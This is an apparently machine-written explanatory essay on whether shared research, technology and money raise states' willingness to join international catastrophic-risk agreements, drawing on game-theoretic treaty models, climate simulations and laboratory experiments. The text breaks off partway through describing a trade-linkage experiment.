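# Does shared scientific and technological benefit increase states' willingness to join international catastrophic-risk agreements?

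## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Catastrophic-risk agreements are international accords by which states try to prevent or limit harm on a continental or global scale, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or the loss of the ozone layer. Many also offer members equipment, training, money, research results or medicines. Giving other states access to such things is called benefit sharing. The question is whether benefit sharing makes states more willing to join, when the main benefit of these agreements, safety, ought to be motive enough.

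Every state gains when the risk of a global catastrophe falls, whether or not it has joined an agreement to reduce that risk. The survival of the species is a global public good, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture at the University of Tasmania. If one country pays for safer laboratories, the risk falls for every country, so each government has reason to hope that the others will pay.

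### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Whiteside's (2009) review of a book on public goods uses the textbook example, a lighthouse. Its light reaches every ship, and one captain's use of it leaves no less for others. A shipowner who refuses to pay for the lamp can still use the light, which is called free riding. Now suppose the owners who pay also share a sheltered dock and can shut everyone else out. The dock is a club good. An owner who would never have paid for the light alone may pay to use the dock, and those payments help keep the light lit.

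Where benefit sharing works as an inducement, it works through issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one matter a condition for cooperation on another. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* gives the example of two states that link arms reduction to trade, so that a state that breaks its promise on weapons pays higher tariffs.

A small model in Harstad (2024), *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, illustrates how large a members-only benefit might have to be to keep countries in an agreement. Each country's payoff is aX − (k + x)²/2, where x is its own contribution, X is the total of all countries' contributions, a is the value it puts on each unit of that total, and k is a cost parameter. Suppose there are ten countries, with a = 1 and k = 0. Acting alone, each contributes 1 unit and gets 10 − ½ = 9.5. If all ten agree to do what is best for the group, each contributes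 10 units and gets 100 − 50 = 50. But a country that leaves while the other nine contribute 9 units each gets 81 + 1 − ½ = 81.5. The remaining nine have the same incentive to leave. Even with four members left, a country does better by leaving (15.5 against 14), and the incentive disappears only when three remain. Those three form what economists call a stable coalition, a group that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. On these numbers, a members-only benefit would have to be worth 31.5 to every country to keep all ten in, more than three times what each gets with no treaty.

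Harstad points out that real treaties often have far more than three members and that other payoff functions give other answers, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The more important point is that the more the members do, the more a state gains by staying out.

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology), says a lasting club needs something members can share, dues that each member finds worth paying, a cheap way to exclude or penalise outsiders, and a membership that no one wants to leave. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had no such way to exclude or penalise outsiders. "There were no penalties for dropping out," Nordhaus said in a talk reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). As first designed, the protocol would have covered 63% of the world's 1990 emissions.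 Then the United States withdrew, no middle-income or developing countries took on limits, and emissions grew faster outside the treaty than inside it. By 2012 the protocol covered barely a fifth of world emissions.

### Five kinds of benefit

The phrase "benefit sharing" covers at least five different things, and they differ in how easily members can keep them from outsiders.

Research knowledge means findings, data and methods. Once someone publishes it, other countries can use it without paying, which economists call a spillover. Its holders can choose whether to share it. In 1959 Volvo took out an open patent on the three-point seat belt and let every other manufacturer use the design without royalties. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the opposite choice by the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric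 forceps in the early 1600s and hid them for more than three generations. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar instrument that he had invented independently. A state that stays outside a treaty can likewise hope to discover withheld knowledge itself, so the offer of that knowledge becomes a weaker inducement to join over time.

Technology transfer means passing on equipment, designs, licences or skills. It is easier to withhold than a research finding because the holder has to act, for example by shipping machines or training engineers, before anyone benefits. It is also hard to take back. Drumbl's *Poverty, Wealth, and Obligation in International Environmental Law* documents treaties on climate, biodiversity and the ozone layer in which developing countries tied their participation to promises of technology and money.

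Money to cover a state's cost of complying is a side payment, made so that joining leaves the state no worse off. It is the simplest of the five to control, because donors can pay in instalments and stop paying.

Threats to withhold products such as vaccines can lack credibility, even though access to them looks just as easy to withhold. When one country controls an infectious disease, its neighbours import fewer cases, as the economist Scott Barrett notes in *Eradication versus control*. A government that denied vaccines to a country for refusing to join would also raise its own risk, unless it had already protected its population well enough to stop imported cases from spreading.

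A state that takes part in joint research helps choose and do the work, rather than only reading the results. Planning against asteroid strikes includes both kinds of access. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) report in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* that the expert groups involved share data and analysis openly, but that the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group admits only participants able to contribute to space missions. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects several proposals for an international joint laboratory and treats shared AI resources as a reason for states to sign, in addition to the reduction in risk.

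A treaty that offers only published research therefore gives states almost no incentive to join, however valuable the research. The other four benefits can, at least in principle, provide one.

### Five outcomes

"Joining" is also ambiguous. A government first signs an agreement, which announces an intention, then ratifies it and becomes bound. After that it may comply, cheat or withdraw, and the danger may or may not shrink as a result.

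An inducement can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. Harstad, following the political scientist Robert Putnam, treats ratification as a second game with a different player, the legislature, which may give more weight to a treaty's costs than the diplomat who negotiated it. Leaving is another separate decision. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* observes that many governments find it easier to withdraw from an environmental agreement than to sign one, and cites Canada's withdrawal in 2013 from both the International Tropical Timber Organization and the UN Convention to Combat Desertification. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, drawing on work by Hovi and colleagues, concludes that a treaty needs separate incentives for ratifying a deep commitment, remaining in the treaty, and complying with it.

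Whether a state complies with an agreement depends on different conditions from whether it joins. In Harstad's model, if members stop cooperating altogether once they detect cheating, a state bound to the group's best policy complies only if q ≥ 1/δ − 1, where q is the chance that the others detect cheating and δ is the weight the government puts on the next period compared with this one. A government that values the next period at 90% of the present one will comply if the chance of detection is about 11% or more. At 60%, the chance has to be about 67%. A machine handed over on the day of ratification doesn't change this condition. A yearly payment that stops when inspectors find a violation does help, because a state caught cheating would lose it.

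Rhodes and Kemp mapped the governance of global catastrophic risks and found that the institutions responsible often lack clear mechanisms for compliance and enforcement, so wide membership in an agreement is weak evidence of how its members behave.

Even if states comply with an agreement, the danger may not shrink. The states that comply may be ones that could never have caused the harm. The commitments may also be too shallow. Kyoto's cuts, for example, would have had a limited effect on future climate change even if states had extended them indefinitely. The shared benefit may itself be hazardous if it is dual-use technology, which has peaceful uses but can also help cause the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. This is the standing worry about the nuclear bargain, in which states receive peaceful technology in return for forgoing weapons.

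### Where one state can undo the rest, and where a few decide

Some dangers give small or poor states unusual leverage over rich ones, depending on how states' contributions combine. According to Anomaly's (2009) review, Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) ranks global public goods by how many states have to take part. One capable state is enough to deflect an asteroid. Protecting the climate and the ozone layer depends on total effort, so Monaco's absence makes no difference. Disease eradication is a "weakest link" good, which means every state has to take part. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* compares such goods to an island ringed by dykes, where the lowest dyke sets the level of protection for everybody.

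Smallpox shows how much other countries can gain when the last infected country eliminates a disease. Barrett puts international funding for the eradication programme at about US$100 million over roughly ten years, and the world's gain at about US$1.35 billion a year. The United States alone saved some US$150 million a year on vaccination, worth around US$5 billion in present value, or fifty times the whole international bill. It did not pay that whole bill. Donors also free-ride on each other, and the campaign stayed short of money until other countries, Sweden above all, stepped in. Given the size of these gains, a country that still had smallpox could in principle have asked for far more than its costs of eliminating it.

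This leverage requires a credible threat to refuse, though, and Barrett's analysis shows when a state has one. If every country wants to eliminate a disease provided all the others do, each needs only assurance about the others, and its threat to stay out is not credible. If the last country would lose by eliminating the disease even after everyone else had done so, its threat is credible, and *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* concludes that incentives or penalties must then target that country in particular. India and China were in roughly this position in the ozone talks, where their future production could have cancelled out other countries' cuts.

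In the smallpox campaign, foreign help made India able to do what it already wanted to do. India gained about as much from eradication as the United States did, at an extra cost of only about US$17 million, and it had already tried to get rid of the disease by itself but failed because it lacked technical and managerial expertise. Giving a state that ability is a good reason to share expertise, but it is not a case of benefits making a state more willing. The two are easy to confuse when we know only that help arrived and the country took part.

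A promise of benefits may also lead a state to join later and demand more than it would have without the promise. Harstad warns that states that expect side payments have a reason to negotiate harder or to send delegates who are reluctant to cooperate. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, model a recipient that can demand money for a project that benefits everyone, and they find that joint funding has a "dark side" for donors.

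Wide membership matters less where only a few states can cause the harm. In AI, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, with everyone else further back. An agreement that included a hundred other countries but not these two would do little about the most advanced systems. Wide membership becomes more important as other countries advance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt by the United States and China alone would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

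Between two leading rivals, the state that is behind may even have to offer benefits to the state that is ahead, which has the most to lose from a halt. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision as a game in which each side weighs its chance of winning the race, the value of winning and the probability of disaster. A leader with an 80% chance of winning may still prefer a treaty, given plausible values for the other two factors. If it does not, the state that is behind could offer concessions. Rivals also care how much the other side gets, a concern that international relations scholars call relative gains, and shared technology is the sort of benefit that provokes it.

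### What the same state would have done without the offer

Suppose an agreement promises laboratories to its poorer members, and ninety poor countries join. The effect of the promise is ninety minus the number that would have joined without it. Nobody can observe that second number, so every kind of evidence on this question is an attempt to estimate it.

The obvious method is to compare membership in treaties that share benefits with membership in treaties that do not. This comparison can mislead because of a selection effect, meaning that the two groups of treaties may already differ in ways that affect how many states join. The effect can make benefit sharing look more or less effective than it is. Rich states may be most willing to set up a fund when the problem is cheap to solve, so the fund may seem to attract states that would have joined anyway because costs were low. Or negotiators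 may add money where they expect resistance, so treaties with funding may have fewer members even if the money persuaded some states to join.

Such comparisons most often use the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Kyoto Protocol. Barrett attributes their different outcomes to design, especially Montreal's trade sanctions against states that did not join. Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete, and asks why states wrote the two treaties so differently. Part of his answer is that ozone-destroying chemicals had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, while fossil fuels did not. If he is right, the low cost of replacing those chemicals may explain both Montreal's strict terms and its full membership, and comparing only the treaty texts would miss this.

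Rival explanations for why states join include low cost and trade penalties, and trade penalties are a strong one. In the model in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), without sanctions on outsiders the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties could hold a large coalition together. Penalties and members-only benefits both treat members better than outsiders, but a penalty takes away trade the outsider already had, while a members-only benefit withholds something new. Evidence that penalties work therefore does not show that members-only benefits would.

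Great powers can also pressure other states to join. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states through the two countries' influence, with benefits as encouragement and economic sanctions in reserve. If such a coalition formed and grew, it would be very hard to tell whether influence, benefits or sanctions had led states to join. States also respond to their neighbours. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* notes that Europe's convention on cross-border air pollution came about mainly through pressure from the Nordic countries and Germany. Some governments join because they fear the risk itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that many signatories of nuclear treaties believed nuclear war to be an unacceptable risk, and a state with that belief may need no further inducement.

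The most convincing evidence would be a state that refused to join, received an offer of shared benefits, and then joined, while its compliance costs, the pressure on it and its view of the danger stayed the same. These factors seldom all stay constant. Governments' own statements are weaker evidence. Many have said they will join if someone pays, but a government that hopes to be paid would say so whether or not it already planned to join.

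## Models of linking shared research to a treaty

Economists can use a formal model to isolate the effect of shared research on treaty membership. They hold constant the states, their costs and the size of the danger, which can all change at once in real negotiations, and then add an offer of shared research. Any change in membership in the model is the effect of that offer. The result depends on their assumptions about how governments decide and how knowledge spreads. Economists have built most of these models for climate change, so the results may not apply to dangers that don't fit the same assumptions.

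### The two-stage game

Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, set out the game that most of this work uses. Each country first decides independently whether to sign. The signatories then choose their policy together, as a single player would, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is profitable if every member does better than it would with no agreement. Stability is the stricter test, applied to one country at a time, assuming that all the others keep their decisions.

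Suppose ten identical states face a shared danger. A state that acts against it gives up 3.5, and its action is worth 1 to each of the ten, itself included. No state acts alone, since it would give up 3.5 to get 1. Three members of an agreement wouldn't act either, since each would give up 3.5 to get 3. Four members do act, since each gets 4 and is left with 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver would get nothing, so all four stay. The six outsiders each get 4 without acting, while a fifth member would be left with only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so none of them joins and the agreement of four is stable.

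An agreement of ten states is not stable. Each member gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, but a state that leaves still gets 9 from the actions of the other nine, a net gain of 2.5.

Now suppose members share research that gives each of them a benefit of g for every fellow member and gives outsiders nothing. Members share the research whether or not they go on to act against the danger. In a group of ten, each member gains an extra 9g, so all ten stay if 9g is at least 2.5, or g is at least about 0.28. If outsiders learn half as much as members do, a state that leaves loses only half the benefit, so g must be at least about 0.56. In general, all ten stay if 9g(1 − s) ≥ 2.5, where s is the share of the research that reaches outsiders. As s approaches 1, the required g grows without limit.

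With g at 0.3 and no leakage to outsiders, the payoffs for some sizes of agreement are these:

| Members | Staying, no shared research | Staying, g = 0.3 | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 9 |

All ten states now stay, but a group of four is still stable too, because joining would cut a fifth state's payoff from 4 to 2.7. Groups of five to nine lose members until four remain. A treaty that opens with four members therefore stays at four, although it would hold all ten if they joined together. For the research alone to attract a fifth state, g would have to reach 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625, more than twice the value needed to keep all ten in. So a benefit large enough to stop states leaving can be much too small to make them join. One remedy is a clause that brings the treaty into force only once all ten have signed. Laboratory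 experiments with climate clubs can test whether real players coordinate on the larger group.

The assumption that the other members stay when one leaves matters as much as the research does. Some theorists assume instead that a single departure makes the whole agreement collapse. A state that leaves the group of ten then gets 0 instead of 9, so all ten stay even without shared research. But the nine remaining members would each have to give up 5.5 to punish the tenth, and it is hard to see why they would.

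### Research as a club good

In the early 1990s, economists began studying issue linkage in environmental treaties as a way to deal with countries' uneven gains. If some countries gain from cooperating on one issue and others from cooperating on another, an agreement covering both can leave all of them better off. In *Back to Kyoto?*, Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) give a reason to prefer linkage to side payments: when money is on offer, a state outside the treaty can exaggerate the cost of joining, and donors can understate their gains.

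Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, instead used linkage to discourage free riding. They tied an environmental agreement that benefits every country, but that countries are tempted to leave, to a research agreement that countries want to stay in. El-Sayed and Rubio (2013), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, describe a later version of the model. Each country has one firm selling in a single world market, and new technology lowers the firms' emissions and production costs. Members share what they learn only with each other. Carraro and Siniscalco gave a numerical example in which every country signs.

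That example assumes complete exclusion (s = 0). Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, adds that Carraro and Siniscalco did not calculate how much the countries gain from cooperating, so full membership in the example is not yet evidence that pollution would fall much.

Research that gives members an advantage can also give them a reason to keep others out. In Carraro and Siniscalco's model, a member's firms profit from producing more cheaply than their rivals, and that advantage fades as more countries share the technology. Beyond some size, each new member makes the existing ones worse off, so the members refuse to admit some countries that would like to join, while other countries free ride. This is a problem for a treaty against a global danger, which usually needs as many capable states as possible. It is less of a problem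 if the shared knowledge is valuable for reasons other than commercial advantage, as medical research often is.

States also have to agree to link the two issues. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, add an earlier stage to the game, in which countries vote on linkage and any one of them can block it. Linkage can bring more countries into the environmental treaty, but it can also shrink the research club, because some countries will give up the research to avoid the cost of cutting emissions. The linked agreement is never larger than the research club would have been without linkage. Countries therefore vote for linkage only if a larger environmental treaty is worth more to them than the research partners they lose.

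The ten-state game illustrates the stakes of that vote. With g at 0.3 and research kept separate from the treaty, all ten states share research, which gives each of them 2.7, and four of them act against the danger. In total, those four get 3.2 each and the other six get 6.7 each. If linkage brings all ten into the treaty, each gets 9.2. If only four join the linked treaty, they get 1.4 each and the other six get 4 each, so every state is worse off than without linkage. Making research conditional on membership is therefore risky when nobody knows how many states will accept the condition.

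### Breakthrough technologies

Barrett's *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) examines whether a treaty would work better if it focused on a technology that could eliminate emissions. In the model, countries first pay for the research. Anyone can then use the resulting knowledge, but adopting the technology costs each country a fixed amount, which is more than that country gains. A second treaty is then used to try to get countries to adopt it.

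Much as with ordinary treaties, many countries join only when the treaty does little for them. Research has solved the technical problem, but each country still prefers that the others pay for adoption. Barrett's exception is a technology with increasing returns, which becomes more attractive to each country as others adopt it, so late adopters have their own reasons to follow. A new aviation fuel might be like this, since it is more useful to an airline when foreign airports stock it too.

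Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, replied that Barrett had treated the cost of adopting a technology as fixed, when research can lower it. In their model, countries decide whether to join the agreement before the research is done. In their example with 20 countries, each adoption is worth 1 to every country, and adopting costs a country 225 divided by total research spending.

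Without a treaty, the 20 countries can still reach an outcome in which each spends 11.25 on research, or 225 in total. This lowers the cost of adoption to 1, so every country adopts and ends up with 20 − 1 − 11.25 = 7.75. A coalition of 16 spends only 60 on research, or 3.75 per member, and adoption costs each member another 3.75. Each member ends up with 16 − 7.5 = 8.5, which is more than without a treaty, and the four outsiders get 16 each. Members stay because, if one left, the other 15 could get only about 7.25 each as a coalition, so they would disband and every country would get 7.75.

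The result depends heavily on what countries expect to happen if the treaty fails. Without a treaty, countries could also end up spending nothing because none expects the others to spend. If they expected this to follow a break-up, the stable coalition would have ten members, who would get about 0.5 each. Hoel and de Zeeuw's average benefit of 10 per country, compared with 13.3 in the best possible case, is a good result for a model of this kind, but it assumes that countries would cooperate quite well even if the treaty failed.

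In this model, too, no one withholds knowledge. Research helps because it makes the danger cheaper to remove, for outsiders as much as for members. The model supports spending on research under a treaty, but it does not show that offering research only to members persuades states to sign.

El-Sayed and Rubio restore the members-only benefit in a model where members pool all their research and outsiders learn a fraction of it. Members set their research budgets jointly to do what is best for the group. In the model, a stable agreement never has more than six members, however many countries there are. With ten countries, six stay if outsiders learn no more than 5% of what others discover, five if they learn up to 24%, four up to 48%, and three above that.

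To find out why, El-Sayed and Rubio removed the joint budget and required members only to share their results. All ten countries then stayed at every level of leakage, but each chose a small research budget. In an example with 2.5% leakage to outsiders, members of the full group spend 0.2 each, compared with 2.0 under the joint budget. Emissions fall by about 2% instead of 20%, and the countries get only 18.7% of the gains that full cooperation could bring. With 100 countries, they would get less than 2%. States stay in the research-sharing agreement because it requires so little of them, so judging its success by membership alone would be misleading.

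In 2015, Rubio got a much more hopeful result from a similar model that adds a decision on how much energy to produce. It concentrates on research that eliminates a country's emissions completely, which the earlier paper had not explored. The model again has ten countries, and outsiders learn 5% of what others discover. When each unit of emissions does very little damage (0.002), six countries form a stable agreement. When the damage is 0.107, all ten do. Each member then spends 0.1 on research and gets a net benefit of 49.90. A country that left would spend slightly less, 0.077, but its net benefit would fall to 49.01 because it would use a dirtier technology, produce less energy and suffer from its own remaining emissions. When the damage is 0.25, a country that left would have to spend more on research than it did as a member.

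Full membership here raises each country's net benefit by 23% at the middle level of damage and by 59% at the highest. At the lowest level, where full membership is unstable, the gain is about 0.2%.

The crucial difference between the two results is how a new member affects the others' burden. In the case El-Sayed and Rubio analysed, a larger group takes more countries' interests into account and so asks each member to spend more, which makes leaving more tempting. In Rubio's more hopeful cases, a fixed amount of research finishes the job, and once the group has enough members to do it, each new one reduces the others' share. Developing an asteroid defence or a vaccine nearly fits this description. A ban on a weapon hardly does, because shared research cannot complete it and states have to keep complying for as long as the weapon can be built.

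Rubio's result also requires members to keep some of their knowledge advantage over outsiders. If outsiders could use everything the members learned, a country would lose no knowledge by leaving. With ten countries, the proof covers leakage of up to about 68%. Within that range, more leakage lowers the level of damage at which full membership becomes stable, the opposite of what happens in the simple ten-state game. More leakage has this effect partly because an outsider's own research then also cuts emissions in other countries, so the outsider has reason to spend more on research and saves less by leaving.

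### An offer to bring the United States back to Kyoto

After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Buchner and colleagues simulated an attempt to persuade it to return. In the simulation, the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union offered the United States research cooperation on condition that it met its Kyoto target.

Their model divides the world into six regions: those four, China and the rest of the world. It extends Nordhaus's RICE model of the economy and the climate. Each region chooses how much to invest, how much to spend on research and, unless it has accepted a Kyoto target, how far to cut emissions. Research builds up a stock of knowledge that raises output and lowers emissions per unit of output. Some of that knowledge reaches every country, but members of the research club get an extra share, β, which the economists set at six values from 0.10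 to 1.50. They also ruled out international trading in emission permits, which gave the offer its best chance of working, because trading makes the targets cheaper to meet and so makes research less valuable.

All four regions do better under the linked agreement than under the status quo when β is 0.66 or more. The United States is the hardest to satisfy because it would have to start paying for emission cuts, while the others had already committed to theirs, and because it spends heavily on research, which benefits its partners a lot. The other three regions gain at every value of β. The American gain at 0.66 is small, less than 0.1% of discounted consumption up to 2050. The economists tested no values between 0.33 and 0.66, so the true threshold may be somewhat lower.

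If leaving means losing the research, the United States has no reason to leave once it has joined, as long as β is at least 0.20. The agreement would therefore hold at every value of β that makes the offer attractive.

The weakness is that the partners might not carry out the threat to exclude the United States. The United States would most like to join the research without cutting its emissions. If it insisted on this, its partners would have to choose between excluding it and giving in, and over the period to 2050 no value of β makes all three better off excluding it. With β at 0.66, the European Union gets 27.93 if it excludes the United States and 27.98 if it gives in. The partners would lose more from the end of research cooperation than the United States would, and in this model the research is worth more to them than the American emission cuts. An American government that understood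 this could refuse to cut emissions and still expect to get the research.

Some of these comparisons are fragile. Over the shorter period to 2010, exclusion benefits the partners at β values of 0.20 and 0.66 but not at 0.10, 0.33, 1.00 or 1.50. A real economic effect is unlikely to appear and disappear this way as β rises, and the differences are often well under 1%. Buchner and colleagues say they are looking for mechanisms, not precise quantities. The mechanism is plausible even without precise figures. A threat to exclude a state from joint research is weakest when that state has the most to contribute, and a leading technological power is often also the holdout that matters most.

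Trade penalties have a similar weakness. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty may not be credible or legitimate, although the ozone treaty did limit trade with non-members. He recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements instead.

Since all the regions wanted research cooperation, Buchner and colleagues also asked what would happen if countries dropped the emission targets and cooperated on research alone, an idea similar to one Barrett proposed in 2001. The research agreement was profitable and stable once β reached 0.20, both for the four regions and for the whole world. But with four regions cooperating, global emissions were about 13% higher in 2010 and 48% higher in 2050 than with the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union meeting their Kyoto targets. With every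 region cooperating, they were about 2% and 10% higher.

Emissions per unit of output rose too, by nearly as much as total emissions. Buchner and colleagues attribute this to the extra research doing more for economic growth than for cleaner production. Part of the increase occurred simply because three regions no longer had any targets to meet. The model also has only one kind of research, which serves both growth and cleaner production, and it leaves out the technical standards that Barrett wanted alongside the research. The 48% is therefore not a forecast of what a well-designed research treaty would do. The result does show that a benefit can attract every state and still add to the danger, which could happen wherever the shared knowledge also speeds up the hazardous activity. When countries in the model combined research cooperation with emission targets, global emissions fell below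 the level the Kyoto Protocol aimed for.

### Selling the technology to outsiders

A club can charge outsiders for its knowledge instead of withholding it or giving it away. Greaker and Hjort (2023), in *International cooperation on the environment*, model a club whose members put their patents into a common pool. Each member government pays a fixed sum towards research that may fail. If the research succeeds, members use the technology for free, outsiders pay for a licence, and the members share the income. The club charges the highest price at which every outsider still buys.

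Charging outsiders a licence fee is a more believable threat than refusing to supply the technology, because members earn money by carrying it out. Outsiders also get the technology and cut their own emissions further. A fee is the more sensible penalty when the whole world benefits from everyone using a technology.

Greaker and Hjort include a minimum-participation rule, so the club forms only if a certain number of countries join. If the research is too expensive for any country to attempt alone, each of these countries knows that if it stays out, there will be no club and no technology. The members also agree in advance how much each will cut emissions for any given number of members. They set these cuts so that no country gains by leaving after the research has succeeded.

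In an example with ten countries from Greaker and Hjort's draft, all ten join the club over a middle range of research costs at which none would have invested alone. At higher costs, only three or four join, though this is still better than no research at all. Some numbers in the draft are inconsistent, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact values. For example, if each of ten countries has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 65%, not the 72% printed in the draft.

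The pattern is weaker if countries would do some research anyway, because losing the club then matters less to them. Greaker and Hjort also find that high participation is harder to achieve when research is expensive. The scheme works only if outsiders respect the patents or members keep the technology secret. It also does not fully solve the problem that Buchner and colleagues found. Licence fees work well on a country that mainly wants to buy technology, but the European Union and Japan wanted the United States for the research it would do, and a licence fee would not replace that research.

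### Simulations that disagree

Other simulations of research cooperation give conflicting results. In his survey, Rubio lists Kemfert (2004) and Lessmann and Edenhofer (2011) among the studies finding that technology agreements can increase membership. He lists Nagashima and Dellink (2008) and Nagashima and colleagues (2011) as finding otherwise.

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what research does. In Nagashima and Dellink's simulation, as El-Sayed and Rubio describe it, knowledge from abroad lowers the cost of cutting emissions, but the amount that crosses borders depends on a level of technology fixed in advance. These spillovers did little to make agreements more successful. In the 2011 paper's model, technology responds to policy but there are no knowledge spillovers, and stable coalitions were again smaller when the gains from cooperation were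 large.

The kind of research also matters. Lessmann and Edenhofer (2011), in *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability*, find that research cooperation raises participation less, and helps the environment less, when it focuses on technology for cutting emissions. This fits the logic of club goods, since outsiders enjoy part of the benefit when members' research reduces emissions, whereas the gains from research that makes members' industries more productive can stay largely with the members. Treaty designers may therefore have to choose between research that bears most directly on the danger, which is a weaker inducement to join, and general industrial research, which is a stronger one but can also increase the activity that causes the harm, as in Buchner and colleagues' simulation.

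Modellers also differ on what counts as success. Rubio lists a 2004 paper by Buchner and Carraro among the favourable papers. The research-only agreement in the 2002 simulation would also count as favourable if membership were the measure, although its effect on emissions made it a failure.

More recent theory has not settled the matter. In *Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers*, Eichner and Kollenbach model countries that choose their emissions, research and investment in renewable energy over time. In the model, both joint research and technology transfer among members can enlarge the stable coalition. But when they fitted the model to data, the stable coalition under a complete contract was still quite small.

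Battaglini and Harstad, whose work Rubio and El-Sayed both discuss, find that leaving technology out of a treaty can increase participation. If a treaty fixes emissions but not investment, countries have reason to underinvest in clean technology before each new round of talks, because having already invested weakens their bargaining position. A long-lasting treaty avoids this problem, but in their model only large coalitions commit to one, so countries have a reason to join and keep the coalition large. If the treaty also covers investment, that reason disappears and most countries prefer to free-ride. Carraro and Siniscalco's model implies the opposite advice, mainly because it treats research as a reward for members rather than as something countries hold back in order to bargain.

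Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the familiar conclusion that stable coalitions are small comes from examples with particular cost and benefit formulas. The same caution applies to the examples in which research makes coalitions large.

Many of the theoretical models also treat all countries as identical, so they cannot predict which states would join a treaty in return for shared research. Buchner and colleagues' simulation does distinguish between regions. In it, China and the rest of the developing world would join a research agreement with no other obligations. But the simulation tested offering research in return for emission cuts only on the United States, the region with the least to gain from that bargain.

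## Experiments with players and voters

The models assume that governments work out their best move and expect others to do the same. In laboratory experiments, people play similar games for money while researchers vary the rules. The players are usually students and the stakes a few euros, but the results can show whether people join when a model predicts they will.

### A club that penalises outsiders

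In *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, Casari and Tavoni (2024) tested a version of Nordhaus's climate club with 315 students in Bologna. They played 30 rounds in groups of three, with each player representing a country of a different size. In each round, every player received 12 points, worth 36 cents, and either kept them all or paid them all into a common account. A large player's contribution returned 8 points to each of the three, a medium player's 6 and a small player's 4. If everyone contributed, each player ended the round with 18 points instead of 12. But even the large player got back only 8 points from its own contribution of 12, so a purely selfish player would keep the points.

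In the club version, players could also sign a treaty. Signatories contributed only if at least one other player signed, and they had to fine anyone who kept the money. For each fine, the signatory lost 1 point and the fined player lost 2 points if large, 5 if medium or 8 if small. Small players lost the most because trade sanctions hurt small economies most. Fined players could fine the signatories back at the same rates. Three other versions tested parts of this design.

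| Version | Players contributing | Points before fines | Points after fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No club | 43.5% | 14.76 | 14.76 |
| Conditional promises only | 40.8% | 14.47 | 14.47 |
| Fines only | 50.5% | 15.19 | 13.59 |
| Promises and fines, chosen separately | 51.6% | 15.13 | 13.86 |
| Club | 56.5% | 15.37 | 13.74 |

The club raised contributions by 13 percentage points, though a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the club had no effect. Intentions to contribute rose more, by 22 percentage points, because some players signed the treaty and found no partner. The extra contributions earned each player about 0.6 points a round, but fines and the cost of imposing them took away 1.6, so players ended up poorer. Fines reduced earnings because many players did not give in to the threat of them, and 60% of those who chose to keep their money in the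 club version also chose to retaliate if fined.

Small players lost the most, earning 12.8 points a round with the club and 15.3 without it, while large players earned slightly more with the club. Under the game's payoffs, a small player's contribution of 12 points returned only 12 points to the whole group, so forcing small players to contribute couldn't make the group richer.

Casari and Tavoni call their design a stress test because Nordhaus had assumed that sanctions cost the club nothing and that outsiders would not retaliate. Their club also offered no members-only benefit, and a treaty that offered one instead of imposing fines could avoid the losses that fines caused. Their results for conditional promises are more relevant here. They estimate that more than four in five of the players who promised to contribute if someone else did would have contributed anyway. *Decentralized voluntary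 agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2024) also reports disappointing results from tests of pledges, financial penalties and peer evaluation, both separately and together.

### Voting on whether to link

In Casari and Tavoni's experiment, the researchers decided whether a club was possible, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, let the players decide whether to link trade to a public good. The four main versions of their experiment used 400 students at two German universities, in groups of five.

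Each player chose between keeping 5 tokens and contributing, which gave 2 tokens to everyone in the group. Players also earned 3 tokens from each trading partner in the high-trade version and 1 in the low-trade version. Without linkage, everyone traded with everyone. With linkage, contributors traded only with other contributors, and non-contributors traded only among themselves.

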